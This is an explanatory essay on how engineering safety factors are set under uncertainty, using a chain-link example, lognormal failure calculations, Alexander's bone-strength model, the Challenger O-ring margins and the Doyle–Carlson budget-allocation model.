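# How large safety factors should be when no one can say in advance which part will fail

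## What a safety factor is and what it guards against

A safety factor is the ratio between the load a part can bear and the load its designer expects it to meet. Builders have probably always added some extra strength for safety, but they started putting a number on it fairly recently. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, traced the term to an engineering manual that W. J. M. Rankine published in 1858. In the 1860s the German railroad engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension.

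A chain of ten links has to lift 10 tonnes. A link's strength is proportional to the steel in it, and the smith has enough steel to make every link bear 21 tonnes. One link will lose half its strength to a hidden flaw, and nobody knows which. If the smith spreads the steel evenly, the chain holds, because the flawed link can still carry 10.5 tonnes. Suppose instead that the smith distrusts the link next to the hook and doubles its strength to 42 tonnes. That leaves enough steel for the other nine to bear only about 18.7 tonnes each. If the flaw is in the link by the hook, the chain would hold even if that link lost three quarters of its strength. If the flaw is in any other link, that link can carry only 9.3 tonnes, and the chain breaks.

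The words for this problem apply well beyond chains. The load is the demand on a part, which may be a force, the traffic on a network or the difficulty of a situation. Capacity is the largest load the part can bear before it fails. Two measures of reserve follow:

safety factor = capacity ÷ expected load

margin = capacity − expected load

Each link in the evenly built chain has a safety factor of 2.1 and a margin of 11 tonnes. In some fields the margin is the natural measure. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep airplanes a minimum distance apart. A failure mode is one way a part can fail, so a link that can stretch, snap or crack from fatigue has at least three. A chain is a series system, which means it fails if any part fails. A second chain, hung slack beside the first to catch the load, would be a layer, which is a safeguard meant to prevent harm even if the other safeguards fail.

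Aerospace documents use some of these words differently. *White Paper on Factors of Safety*, a NASA review (Raju, Stadler and colleagues, 2012), treats the factor as a multiplier fixed in advance. The designer multiplies the highest expected load, the "limit load", by this factor to get the "ultimate load" that the part must survive. The "margin of safety" is the part's actual strength divided by the ultimate load, minus one. If the required factor were 2, each 21-tonne link would have a margin of safety of 21/20 − 1, or 0.05. A part with a margin of zero would still be twice as strong as the highest expected load requires.

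A part also has more than one safety factor. Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure* explains that, for aircraft, each margin applies to one load condition, one location on the part and one mode of failure. A link with a factor of 2.1 against a steady pull may have a much lower factor against fatigue.

### Factors in practice

Required factors against breakage vary widely. Some of those below are law, others agency standards or common practice.

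| Part | Factor |
|---|---|
| Space Shuttle external tank, static pressure loads | 1.25 |
| Metal spacecraft structure, NASA standard | 1.4 |
| Airliner structure, US law | 1.5 |
| Members of ordinary buildings | about 2 |
| Spacecraft structure qualified by analysis alone, NASA Goddard guidance | 2.6 |
| Pressure vessels | 3.5 to 4 |
| Ropes of hoists that carry people, US workplace rules | 7.6 at 50 feet a minute, 10.25 at 500 |

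The airliner factor of 1.5 is in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), and the code's online edition, the eCFR, gives the same factor for rotorcraft. A hoist rope gets five to seven times the factor of an airplane wing, although people's lives depend on both. The rope wears, bends over pulleys and is jerked harder at higher speeds, and a thicker rope costs a building site little. An airplane has to carry any extra weight in its wings on every flight. Aviation can use a low factor because it spends heavily on determining its loads and the properties of its materials.

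Better knowledge allows a smaller safety factor. According to Raju and colleagues, the factor depends on how accurately engineers understand and model the structure, how well they know the material and how tightly they control manufacture. NASA initially used a factor of 1.4 for the Shuttle's external tank, then cut it to 1.25 for static pressure loads once flight experience, manufacturing data, models and tests justified the change. Conversely, US rules for small airplanes, in the eCFR, require an additional "special factor" for a part whose critical design value is uncertain, that is likely to deteriorate before its normal replacement, or that varies appreciably because of uncertain manufacturing or inspection. The 1.4 in NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* is a minimum, and a project may use a lower factor only with an adequate risk assessment.

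Extra strength can make up for missing knowledge only up to a point. In *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, Zipay, Modlin and Larsen complain that a factor of 2.0 for untested parts spread through the Shuttle and space station programs until engineers cited it as a reason not to test. They point out that a high factor does not protect against a brittle material or a designer's misunderstanding of which parts carry the load.

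### What the reserve is for

Engineers disagree about what a safety factor covers. According to Hansson's summary, standard accounts of structural mechanics say it covers loads higher than foreseen, materials worse than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the part fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Zipay and colleagues say it covers only loads above the design limit, the deflections that come with those loads, and parts that are within tolerance but thinner than the analysis assumed. They expressly exclude analysis errors, poor design, variation in materials, and manufacturing mistakes. Raju and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that the factor covers uncertainty in the analysis and ordinary variation in materials, but not uncertainty about external loads.

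A safety factor of 1.5 will carry an airplane through some overloads but not others, and on this point at least the record supports Zipay and colleagues. In 1979 a Boeing 727, TWA Flight 841, rolled out of control over Michigan and fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds. The airplane was substantially damaged, but all 89 people aboard survived. In 1966 a Boeing 707, BOAC Flight 911, broke up near Gotemba in Japan when it met a gust load far above its design limit.

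Much of the disagreement comes from the other precautions each industry takes. Extra metal helps whatever the cause of the shortfall, but any margin used up by one problem is unavailable for another. If a wing leaves the factory 20 percent weaker than designed, a factor of 1.5 has already fallen to 1.2. Aerospace engineers deal with variable materials separately, by using deliberately low strength values in their calculations and controlling quality strictly, and they keep the factor for overloads. A builder without those controls needs a larger factor, because it has to cover all five sources of error. Judging whether a factor is adequate therefore requires knowing which sources of error other precautions already cover.

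### Three states of knowledge

How much the smith can do about the bad link depends on what the smith knows. In the easiest case, the smith knows both the failure modes and their probabilities, because the supplier has broken thousands of links and found a bad weld in one of every 500. In a harder case, the smith knows the modes but not their probabilities. Everyone knows that steel corrodes, for example, but no one has yet used this alloy in seawater for as long as twenty years. In the hardest case, the chain may fail in a way that nobody has thought of. The last two cases are often called deep uncertainty.

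Decision theorists use "risk" for choices with known probabilities and "uncertainty" for the rest, including choices where even the possible outcomes are unknown. Hansson argues that pure risk hardly exists outside dice and roulette wheels. Engineers simplify a problem when they treat its probabilities as known. One design usually involves some known probabilities, some unknown probabilities and some unknown outcomes. Failure rates for a familiar component may be fairly well known, but the behavior of users is not. For example, drivers given better brakes have driven faster or braked later.

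A safe design depends on how often very weak samples occur, and even plentiful test data may include too few of them to tell. Suppose a material's measured strength has a standard deviation of 15 percent of its average. A statistician could fit the results with a lognormal curve or a gamma curve, two common shapes. Both put about 16 percent of samples more than 15 percent below the average. But the lognormal curve puts about 2.4 samples in a million below half the average, and the gamma curve about 21. No ordinary test program breaks enough samples to show which is right. Hansson uses the technical term "distribution arbitrariness" for this problem and gives it as a major reason why engineers use safety factors even for dangers they would, in theory, rather treat with probabilities.

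### Hansson's case for factors

Hansson describes four principles that many branches of engineering share. Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of containing it, as when a builder chooses fireproof materials. Safety factors add strength beyond the expected load. Negative feedback shuts a system down when something goes wrong, as when a dead man's handle stops a train because the driver has fallen asleep. Multiple independent barriers keep a single failure from becoming a disaster. For example, Sweden's plan for nuclear waste puts the waste in a copper canister, surrounds it with clay and buries both in deep rock. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, later sorted 24 such principles into four groups and put safety factors in the group called "safety reserves".

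On a purely probabilistic view, a design is safe to the extent that it lowers the calculated risk. Hansson objects with the example of a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analyst calculates that the chance of sinking is so small that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per expected life saved, and therefore recommends leaving them out. Hansson thinks a good engineer should reject this advice because the calculation may be wrong, and an error could be disastrous. The *Titanic*'s builders had divided its hull into sixteen compartments, four of which could flood without danger, and provided lifeboats for only about half the people aboard.

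A probabilist can account for part of this. Suppose the calculated chance of sinking is one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis is badly flawed, and if it is, the ship has a one in a thousand chance of sinking. The true chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible error. The lifeboats may now be worth their price. Hansson would reply that nobody has grounds for either one-in-a-thousand figure, and he doubts that a calculation can correct for the chance that it is wrong. That is a fair reply, but the same doubt would justify a second set of lifeboats and then a third, and his argument gives the engineer no way to decide when to stop.

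Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, recommend using both probabilistic analysis and safety factors. They conclude that probabilistic analysis is particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging what a safety measure achieves, but that in most applications uncertainty keeps it from giving an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers to which no one can assign a meaningful probability. The smith would therefore use the failure records to decide which links deserve attention first, and keep a reserve against what the records leave out. This advice is sensible but limited, because a ranking can include only the failure modes that someone has listed.

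### The probabilists' reply

Engineers began to propose a statistical basis for the safety factor in the 1940s, according to the FESI Bulletin (2018), and the theory of probabilistic design was taking shape by the 1960s. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues bluntly from this theory that the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety. Load and capacity both vary, so their ratio varies too, and on this view a single value of the ratio has engineering significance only as a marker of where the distribution lies.

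A single safety factor doesn't show how much the true factor can vary. *Factor Of Safety In Design Of Timber Structures* gives an example in which the true factor most probably lies between 2.0 and 2.5, but nearly all values fall between 1 and 4. A beam with a factor of 1 has no reserve. Discussing investigations after a failure, Phoon, Uzielli and Sivakumar Babu write in *Some Observations On Role Of Uncertainty In Forensic Geotechnical Engineering* that a design based on a safety factor includes uncertainty "implicitly only". An investigator may find only the factor, with no record of whether the designer allowed for weak soil.

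Raju and colleagues trace the safety factor of 1.5 for aircraft to a 1930s aluminum alloy that broke at 1.5 times the stress at which it began to deform permanently. Zipay and colleagues reject that explanation because the US Air Corps had already adopted 1.5 for tail loads, and because the same ratio in the materials of the day ranged from 1.25 to 1.85. They think 1.5 lasted because airplanes built to it flew safely. The spacecraft factor of 1.4 came from a study for the booster of the X-20, a planned military spaceplane, and its originators meant it to be used with a separate factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation. NASA programs later accepted 1.4 with the second factor reduced to 1.0. They added other safeguards, such as updating the ascent software on launch day to limit loads, but anyone who saw only the 1.4 would not have known that the second factor had been reduced.

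Hidden assumptions also distort how designers distribute strength. Raju and colleagues write that without a measure of reliability, reliability is unlikely to be consistent throughout a vehicle, and some parts may carry excess weight that doesn't benefit the vehicle as a whole. Two links with the same safety factor can have very different chances of breaking if one supplier's links vary much more in strength than the other's.

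In practice the two camps have moved toward each other. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) combined an allowable risk with an "uncertainty factor" for imperfect knowledge. A study held by NIST, the US standards institute, used reliability methods to select design criteria for reinforced concrete, so that engineers could keep using factors but with a stated basis for their size. *Factors of Safety and Reliability in Geotechnical Engineering* recommends simple reliability calculations as a supplement to conventional ones. These methods usefully make the assumptions visible, but they cannot quantify the risk of a failure mode that no one has listed.

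The smith still has to decide how much steel to buy and how to divide it among the links. If he buys enough for every link to bear 42 tonnes, he doesn't need to guess where the flaw is, because any link could lose three quarters of its strength and still hold. If he buys less, every kilogram he adds to a suspect link must come from the others. Treating all the links the same is also ambiguous, because giving them equal safety factors, equal spending or equal remaining losses can produce three different chains.

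## Choosing the factor for one part, then for many

Before dividing the steel among ten links, the smith has to know how strong one link should be. That depends on how much its load and strength vary, and on how often the smith can tolerate a break.

### One link

A link breaks when its capacity C falls below its load L, or in other words when ln C − ln L is negative. Suppose that both quantities are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow the bell curve, and that they vary independently. The difference between the logarithms then follows a bell curve too. Its center is ln n, where n is the safety factor, taken here as the median capacity divided by the median load. Its standard deviation is the combined spread:

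s = √(s_C² + s_L²)

The chance of failure is the share of this curve that lies below zero. To keep that share down to a chosen level, the center has to be z standard deviations above zero, and any table of the bell curve gives z: 3.09 for a chance of one in 1,000, or 4.26 for one in 100,000. So ln n = z·s, and

n = exp(z·s)

*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* used lognormal curves for load and capacity as early as 1961. A NIST report on load factors for buildings gives the same lognormal formula. It also shows that s_C and s_L are close to the ordinary coefficients of variation (standard deviation divided by average) as long as neither capacity nor load varies by more than about 30 percent. If the strength of the smith's links varies by 12 percent and the load by 16 percent, s is 0.20.

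| Tolerated chance of failure | z | s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 12.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 17.3 |

A link with the smith's factor of 2.1 and a spread of 0.2 would break about once in 10,000 cases. Making it ten times safer takes little extra steel, because the tail of the bell curve falls off quickly. Greater uncertainty requires much more steel, because doubling the spread s squares the factor, so a part that needed a factor of 2.5 would now need 6.4.

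The larger of the two spreads also has a disproportionate effect on the factor, because the spreads combine as squares. If the smith made every link exactly the same strength, the factor for one failure in 1,000 would drop from 1.86 to 1.64. If he could instead make the load perfectly predictable, it would drop to 1.45.

Anyone using the formula must state the period that the chance of failure covers. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, calls practically all statements about reliability meaningless without a stated period. For a chain that will lift ten thousand crates, L is the weight of the heaviest one, and its median is well above the weight of a typical crate. The NIST report uses the largest total load in 50 years.

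The meaning of a safety factor also depends on which strength and load the designer compares. Aerospace engineers divide a deliberately low strength by a deliberately high load, so the margins in both estimates multiply the stated factor. Suppose that only one lifetime in a hundred brings a load above the design load, and only one piece in a hundred is weaker than the design strength. With the smith's spreads, a factor of 1.5 is then equivalent to a factor of about 2.9 between the median strength and the median load. This is one reason why the factor of 1.5 for airliners is less risky than it looks next to the factor of 2 for buildings.

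Finally, the smith has to estimate the spreads from a limited number of tests. *Structural Deterministic Safety Factors Selection Criteria and Verification* (Verderaime, 1992), a NASA paper that calls the usual choice of factors "arbitrary and subjective", describes the standard way to correct for this. A common design value for a material is the strength that 99 percent of pieces will exceed, stated with 95 percent confidence. If strength follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the average, that value is 77 percent of the average with unlimited data, 71 percent after fifty tests, and only 60 percent after ten. The metal is the same in all three cases, but fewer tests give a lower design value, so the designer has to make the part heavier.

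This correction accounts for having too few samples, but not for choosing the wrong curve. According to the NIST report, engineers seldom know these probability laws precisely, and failure probabilities calculated without that knowledge are "notional." They are useful for comparing designs, but nobody should expect the actual failure rate to match the table's figure of one part in 100,000.

### What a break costs

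The smith still has to decide what chance of failure to tolerate. One way is to weigh the drawbacks of extra strength against the harm a break would do. The clearest worked example comes from zoology.

Bones have safety factors too. Hicks and Wang, in *Safety factors as a ‘design’ principle of animal form and function*, trace the idea to a 1906 lecture by the physician Samuel Meltzer, some of whose contemporaries thought that nature was too economical to build in any excess. The zoologist R. McNeill Alexander took it up in 1981 and gave it a mathematical form, which he restated a decade later. An animal pays for a strong bone by growing it and carrying it around. It also pays for a weak one, in the way that a householder pays for insurance: the chance of a fracture times the cost of a fracture. As Alexander (1992), in *Optimization of Skeletal Structure in Vertebrates*, describes it, the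 best factor is the one that minimizes the sum:

total cost = n^(2/3) + F·P(n)

Here P(n) is the lognormal chance of failure from the previous section, and F is the cost of a failure, as a multiple of the cost of growing and using a bone with a safety factor of one. The power of 2/3 fits bending, the main source of stress in most limb bones. If a bone grows thicker without changing shape, its bending strength rises with the cube of its width and its weight with the square, so doubling the strength takes 59 percent more bone.

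At the minimum, a little more strength costs exactly as much as it saves:

(2/3)·n^(2/3) = F·φ(ln n / s) / s

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The equation has no neat solution, but a computer finds one immediately.

| Spread s | Cost of failure F | Best factor | Chance of failure at that factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 2.5 | 1 in 900 |
| 0.3 | 10,000 | 3.6 | 1 in 95,000 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 4.9 | 1 in 260 |
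| 0.6 | 10,000 | 10.4 | 1 in 22,000 |

Making failure a hundred times worse raises the best factor from 2.5 to 3.6, while doubling the spread raises it to 4.9. Someone setting a margin will therefore often do better to find out how variable the load is than to argue about how bad a failure would be. The animal in the third row also breaks its bone more often than the one in the first, even though its bone is twice as strong, because at that spread each further reduction in risk requires too much extra bone to be worthwhile.

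The right factor still depends on how much harm a failure would do. Hicks and Wang mention a textbook factor of 12 for the cable of an elevator, and considerably lower requirements for elevators that lift only food. If s is 0.3 and the loss from a failure is less than about 1.4 times the upkeep of a bone with a factor of one, the total of upkeep and expected loss is lowest with no bone. Alexander expects such a bone to disappear through evolution.

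Total cost rises gently when the factor is above the best value and steeply when it is below. With s = 0.3 and F = 100, a factor of 3.0 costs about 7 percent more than the best factor of 2.5, whereas a factor of 2.0 costs about 35 percent more. Underestimating the spread is likewise more expensive than overestimating it. A designer who believes s is 0.6 when it is really 0.3 chooses a factor of 4.9 and pays about 50 percent more than the minimum, while one who believes s is 0.3 when it is really 0.6 chooses 2.5 and pays two and a half times the minimum, more than three quarters of it for failures. It therefore makes sense to guess high when the spread is in doubt.

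For a chain, the exponent is 1 because a link in tension needs twice the steel to be twice as strong. Added strength therefore costs somewhat more, and the best factor for s = 0.3 and F = 100 falls from 2.5 to 2.3.

### Do bones follow the model?

Alexander reports that the long bones of various animals, measured during strenuous activity, commonly have safety factors between 2 and 5. Yet healed fractures appear in about 0.5 percent of long bones in birds and about 3 percent in some human populations, and these counts exclude animals that died of the injury. In birds, the left and right bones of a pair are nearly equal in strength, so Alexander infers that variation in strength is a minor problem and that bones need reserve strength mainly because loads are unpredictable.

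These figures are compatible with the model. A bone with a factor of 3 and a spread of 0.5 has a 1.4 percent chance of breaking, well within the observed range, and 3 is the optimal factor if the harm from a fracture is about 19 times the upkeep of a bone with a factor of one. But nobody has measured that ratio. The value of 19 was chosen to make the bone optimal, and almost any bone could be made optimal the same way. Alexander considers the model "regrettably difficult to apply quantitatively" because biologists measure the burden of growth and movement in energy and the harm from fracture in deaths, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other.

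The remaining prediction is qualitative: safety factors will be high where failure does much more harm than the added strength would, especially if loads also vary a lot. Alexander's example is the moa, an extinct flightless bird of which some species had immensely thick leg bones. A moa had no predators to run from, so heavy legs did it little harm compared with a fracture. This explanation is plausible, but he fitted it to the bird after the fact.

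The usual factor of about 3 may instead be a by-product of the stiffness that bones need. A thin bone bends, so the muscles attached to it have to be longer and heavier to move the limb as far. Alexander and his colleagues calculated the bone thickness that minimizes the combined weight of bone and muscle, and found that the peak stresses at that thickness correspond to a factor of about 3.

Even measured safety factors depend on what counts as failure. Biologists usually compare the stress that breaks a bone with the highest stress it bears in use. Biewener (2005), in *Biomechanical consequences of scaling*, argues that the stress at which a bone yields is a more likely limit than the stress at which it breaks. Under impact, Biewener adds, the most relevant measure is probably the energy a bone can absorb before it fractures, which is also the hardest to obtain.

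An engineer protecting a factory has an easier problem than Alexander, because steel, repairs and lost production all have prices. But if a failure can kill someone, the engineer also has to compare two things that aren't measured in the same units, and must decide, explicitly or implicitly, how much money to spend to reduce the risk of a death.

### A hundred links

Even a single bone is like a chain, because it can snap at any point along its length. Alexander notes that bending is greatest near the upper end, so the lightest shaft should taper to match. A dog's tibia follows this taper fairly closely, and a kangaroo's follows it less well.

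In a series system of N independent parts, each with a chance p of failing, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − p)^N

which is close to N·p when p is small. The smith's ten links, each with one chance in 10,000 of breaking, make a chain with about one chance in 1,000. A chain of a hundred such links would have about one in 100. To bring it back to one in 1,000, every link has to reach one in 100,000. (This treats the links as equally strong and equally exposed; links that differ call for a different division of the steel.)

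With a spread of 0.2, a chain of a hundred links needs a safety factor of 2.3 to meet the target. A single link would need 1.9, so with a hundred times as many places to fail, each link needs to be only about a quarter stronger. Ten thousand links would need a factor of 2.8.

The growth is modest only because the lognormal curve has a thin tail. Some quantities have much heavier tails. In a power law with exponent 3, the chance that the load exceeds n times its usual value is 1/n³, so doubling the safety factor makes failure one-eighth as likely, whatever the original factor. Under the lognormal curve, each doubling reduces the chance of failure by a greater proportion than the previous one.

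| Number of parts | Factor, lognormal with s = 0.2 | Factor, power law with exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 22 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 46 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 | 215 |

In every row, the whole system has a one in 1,000 chance of failing. With the heavy tail, the factor grows with the cube root of the number of parts, so it rises from 10 for one part to 46 for a hundred. Few designers could use a factor that large, so they would have to keep extreme loads from occurring. Tendons work roughly like this. Hicks and Wang quote Alexander, who observed that some tendons have remarkably low factors and explained that a tendon's load cannot exceed what its own muscle can pull.

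Ordinary tests rarely show which column applies, just as they rarely distinguish the lognormal and gamma curves for materials. But a part can need a much larger factor even without a true power law. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the smith has misunderstood a link and that its real spread is 0.6 instead of 0.2. With a factor of 2.3, the link will then fail about once in 11,000 cases rather than once in 100,000. As with the unsinkable ship, the possible mistake adds more risk than the original calculation included. Getting back to one failure in 100,000 takes a factor of 4.0. The rarer the failure a designer wants to prevent, the more the required factor depends on such mistakes and the less on the ordinary variation that tests can measure.

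### Loads that all the parts share

The calculation for a hundred links treated their failures as independent, but every link in a real chain carries the same load. A very heavy crate strains them all at once, and if the weakest link holds, the others do too.

If the links were identical and only the load varied, they would all hold or all fail together, so a chain of any length would be as safe as a single link and the factor would stay at 1.86. If each link met its own separate load, a chain of a hundred would need a factor of 2.35. The smith's chain lies between these extremes. The load accounts for 64 percent of the combined variance, the square of s, and the factor for a hundred links is 2.28. If the load accounted for 90 percent, the factor would be 2.12.

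So sharing a load weakens the effect of having many parts, but not by much until the shared portion dominates. Garson (1980), in *Failure Mode Correlation in Weakest-Link Systems*, reached the same conclusion for systems with two failure modes, where the correlation between the modes significantly changes the predicted risk only when it is high. Assuming independence therefore slightly overestimates the risk for a series system, but it underestimates the risk for backups, which are useful only if they don't fail together.

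Sharing matters much more when the load has the heavy tail. If the links are nearly identical and the load follows the power law, a chain of a hundred needs a factor of about 10, the same as one link, rather than 46. A designer should find out whether extreme events affect the parts separately or all at once before multiplying a factor to allow for many parts.

### Margins that were not there

A safety factor is reliable only if the load and the capacity belong to the same failure mode and the capacity is the point at which the part stops doing its job. Mistakes in matching them are common. Verderaime writes that investigations have traced most failures to avoidable poor reasoning and incomplete analysis, and few to ignorance or obscure phenomena.

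The NIST report gives an example in which one load partly cancels another. The weight of a tall structure compresses its base with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch, and the design wind pulls one side apart with a stress of 500, leaving a net pull of 100. The material can bear a pull of 200, so the structure appears to have a safety factor of 2. But if the wind load rises by 20 percent, its pull becomes 600 and the net pull reaches the material's limit of 200. The safety factor against wind, the load that varies, is therefore only 1.2. The Ferrybridge cooling towers in England reportedly failed for this reason.

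The Space Shuttle had the best-known illusory safety margin. Its two solid rocket boosters consisted of steel segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against the hot gas inside. On January 28, 1986, gas escaped through a joint in one of *Challenger*'s boosters, and the Shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When rings came back partly burned, the two organizations looked for a depth of erosion they could accept. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers wrote down their reasons for going ahead, and one was that a ring could still seal with three times the 0.038 inch of erosion seen on an earlier cold flight. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident,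 this claim was based on tests in which engineers cut 0.125 inch out of rings and the rings still sealed.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, thought this misused the term. A bridge with a safety factor of three should carry its expected load without any damage, and the factor covers extra loads and hidden flaws. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge doesn't have a factor of three. Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, "There was no safety factor at all". The designers hadn't meant the rings to erode, so any erosion showed that they didn't understand the load.

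The cut rings did seal, as Thiokol's managers could have pointed out, and that is a kind of reserve, but the numbers behind it were weak. The 0.038 inch was one result from one flight. A ring in the same kind of joint had lost 0.053 inch in 1981, which would reduce the factor from 3.3 to 2.4. Feynman noted that some of the data points behind the engineers' formula for predicting erosion were twice as high as the fitted curve and others half as high. If a discrepancy that large is a two-standard-deviation event, s is about 0.35, and a factor of 3 gives an eroding ring roughly one chance in 1,300 of burning past the limit. If it is a one-standard-deviation event, the chance is one in 18. Neither figure includes the strength of the gas jet, which depended on holes in the joint's putty and which nobody could predict.

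An earlier version of the margin had already failed. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *An Accident Rooted in History*, Thiokol calculated in 1984 that erosion of an O-ring could never exceed 0.090 inch and showed that a ring with 0.095 inch missing would still seal. NASA kept approving flights based on that difference, a safety factor of 1.06. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inch and did not seal, leaving only the second ring to hold back the gas. The booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, explained to the commission that 0.090 inch was the most a ring could lose *if it sealed*, so the limit did not cover the worse failure, in which it didn't seal.

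Thiokol's engineers were worried about that worse failure on the eve of the launch. At ignition the pressure bent the joint and opened a gap, and the rubber had to spring back fast enough to follow the metal. In laboratory tests in 1985, the rubber stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes. In the booster, the whole ignition phase lasted 0.6 seconds, and the forecast for the rings was about 29°F. The engineer Roger Boisjoly, who argued against the launch that night, later wrote in *Telecon Meeting* that the main topic was whether the rings would seal at all before the gas destroyed them, not erosion. Even a sound factor of three against erosion could not have shown that they would seal.

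Feynman found the same error, made more gradually, in the Shuttle's main engines. The original certification rule required two samples to each run for twice the certified time without failing, and US aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Then blades began to crack, in one case after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The rule should have limited blades to about half that time, but NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds. About two thirds of the blade sets that ran for longer had cracks, and in later tests some blades cracked after only 1,150 seconds. Defenders of the limit then proposed to count a blade as failed only if it broke completely, which had not yet happened in any engine.

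## Dividing a budget when the chances of failure can be estimated

The hundred links in the chain all needed the same safety factor only because they were alike. In most systems the parts differ, and a designer who can estimate which ones are more likely to fail can usually get more safety from the same budget by spending unevenly. This is targeted hardening, and the main difficulty is knowing how unevenly to spend.

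### Equal savings from the last unit

The expected loss from a failure is its probability times the harm it would do. If the last thousand dollars spent on one part reduces expected loss by less than another thousand would on a different part, the designer can lower the total by moving the money there. When no such move is left, the last thousand dollars spent on each part reduces expected loss by the same amount, and no other division of the budget would lower the total further.

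Suppose that a system will fail once, in one of four modes, with chances of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. Its owner has a budget to divide among the modes. If a mode gets a share r of the budget, failure in that mode causes a loss of 1/r − 1. The loss is 0 if the mode gets the whole budget, 1 if it gets half, 3 if a quarter, and 9 if a tenth.

With equal shares, the loss is 3.00 whichever mode occurs. If the owner moves a hundredth of the budget from the rarest mode to the most common one, the expected loss from the most common falls by 0.108 and the expected loss from the rarest rises by only 0.003. The owner should keep moving budget until the two effects balance. Adding a little budget to a mode with chance p and share r reduces the expected loss by p/r² per unit, because the slope of 1/r is −1/r². This rate is equal across the modes when each share is proportional to the square root of p.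 The four square roots are 0.837, 0.447, 0.283 and 0.141, and dividing each by their total of 1.708 gives the shares.

| Chance of the mode | Best share | Loss if it occurs | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 1.0 | 0.729 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 2.8 | 0.564 |
| 0.08 | 0.17 | 5.0 | 0.403 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 11.1 | 0.222 |

The total expected loss is 1.92, 36 percent less than with equal shares. An owner who used equal shares would need a budget of 1.37 units to get the same expected loss.

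Dividing the budget in proportion to the chances, as many people would, is no better in this example than ignoring the chances. The most common mode would get 70 percent of the budget and the rarest 2 percent. A failure in the rarest mode would then cause a loss of 49, and the total expected loss would again be 3.00.

The best division also leaves the most common failure mode with more than three times the expected loss of the rarest. Shifting more money to the most common mode would raise the total expected loss, because another unit of budget already saves the same amount in all four modes.

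If some failures do more harm than others, the owner can multiply each chance by the relative harm and use the result in place of p. A mode with a chance of 0.02 that does 35 times the harm deserves as much protection as the one with a chance of 0.70.

### How steeply protection reduces the loss

The example is a case of the probability-loss-resource model, which the control engineer John Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson published in 2000. In the model, a designer has a total budget R and chooses the amounts r to minimize

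expected loss = Σ p·f(r), where f(r) = (1/d)·(r^(−d) − 1)

The number d describes how quickly extra protection reduces the loss. The slope of f is −r^(−(d+1)), so the last unit saves the same everywhere when p/r^(d+1) is the same for every mode. Each share is therefore proportional to

p^(1/(1+d))

The four-mode example has d = 1, which gives the square root. *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* (Doyle and Carlson, 2000) connects d to the number of dimensions in which a failure can spread. In a long, narrow shed, a fire spreads along one line. Doubling the number of fire walls halves the length of each compartment, so a fire destroys half as much and d = 1. In a forest, a fire spreads in two directions. Doubling the length of firebreak, laid out as a grid, halves both the length and width of each patch, so a fire burns a quarter as much and d = 2. By the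 same reasoning, d = 3 for a solid block divided by walls in all three directions. In other cases, d is just a number that fits the relation between spending and loss.

The shares for the four modes become more equal as d rises:

| Chance of the mode | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
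| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

When d is high, a thinly protected mode does enormous damage, and adding a little protection prevents much of it. The case d = 0, in which the loss is proportional to −log r, comes from data compression, where the best code gives short code words to common symbols and long ones to rare ones. In the table, d = 0 is the only case where dividing the budget in proportion to the chances of failure is right.

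In all these versions the loss grows without limit as r approaches zero, so every mode gets some of the budget. Under other assumptions a mode can get nothing. *Least-Cost Allocations of Reliability Investment* works out the best division when a part's chance of failure falls exponentially with spending. Suppose that all four modes would do the same finite harm without protection, and that each tenth of the budget spent on a mode halves its expected loss. The best shares are then 0.50, 0.32, 0.18 and zero. The three protected modes each end up with an expected loss of 0.022 times the full harm, while the rarest mode, unprotected, has an expected loss of only 0.020 times the full harm. The d = 1 and exponential curves give the most common mode nearly the same share, but only the d = 1 curve gives the rarest mode any protection. Whether the rarest mode should be protected depends on how much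 the first small amount of protection achieves, which a designer who has never left a mode unprotected will not have measured.

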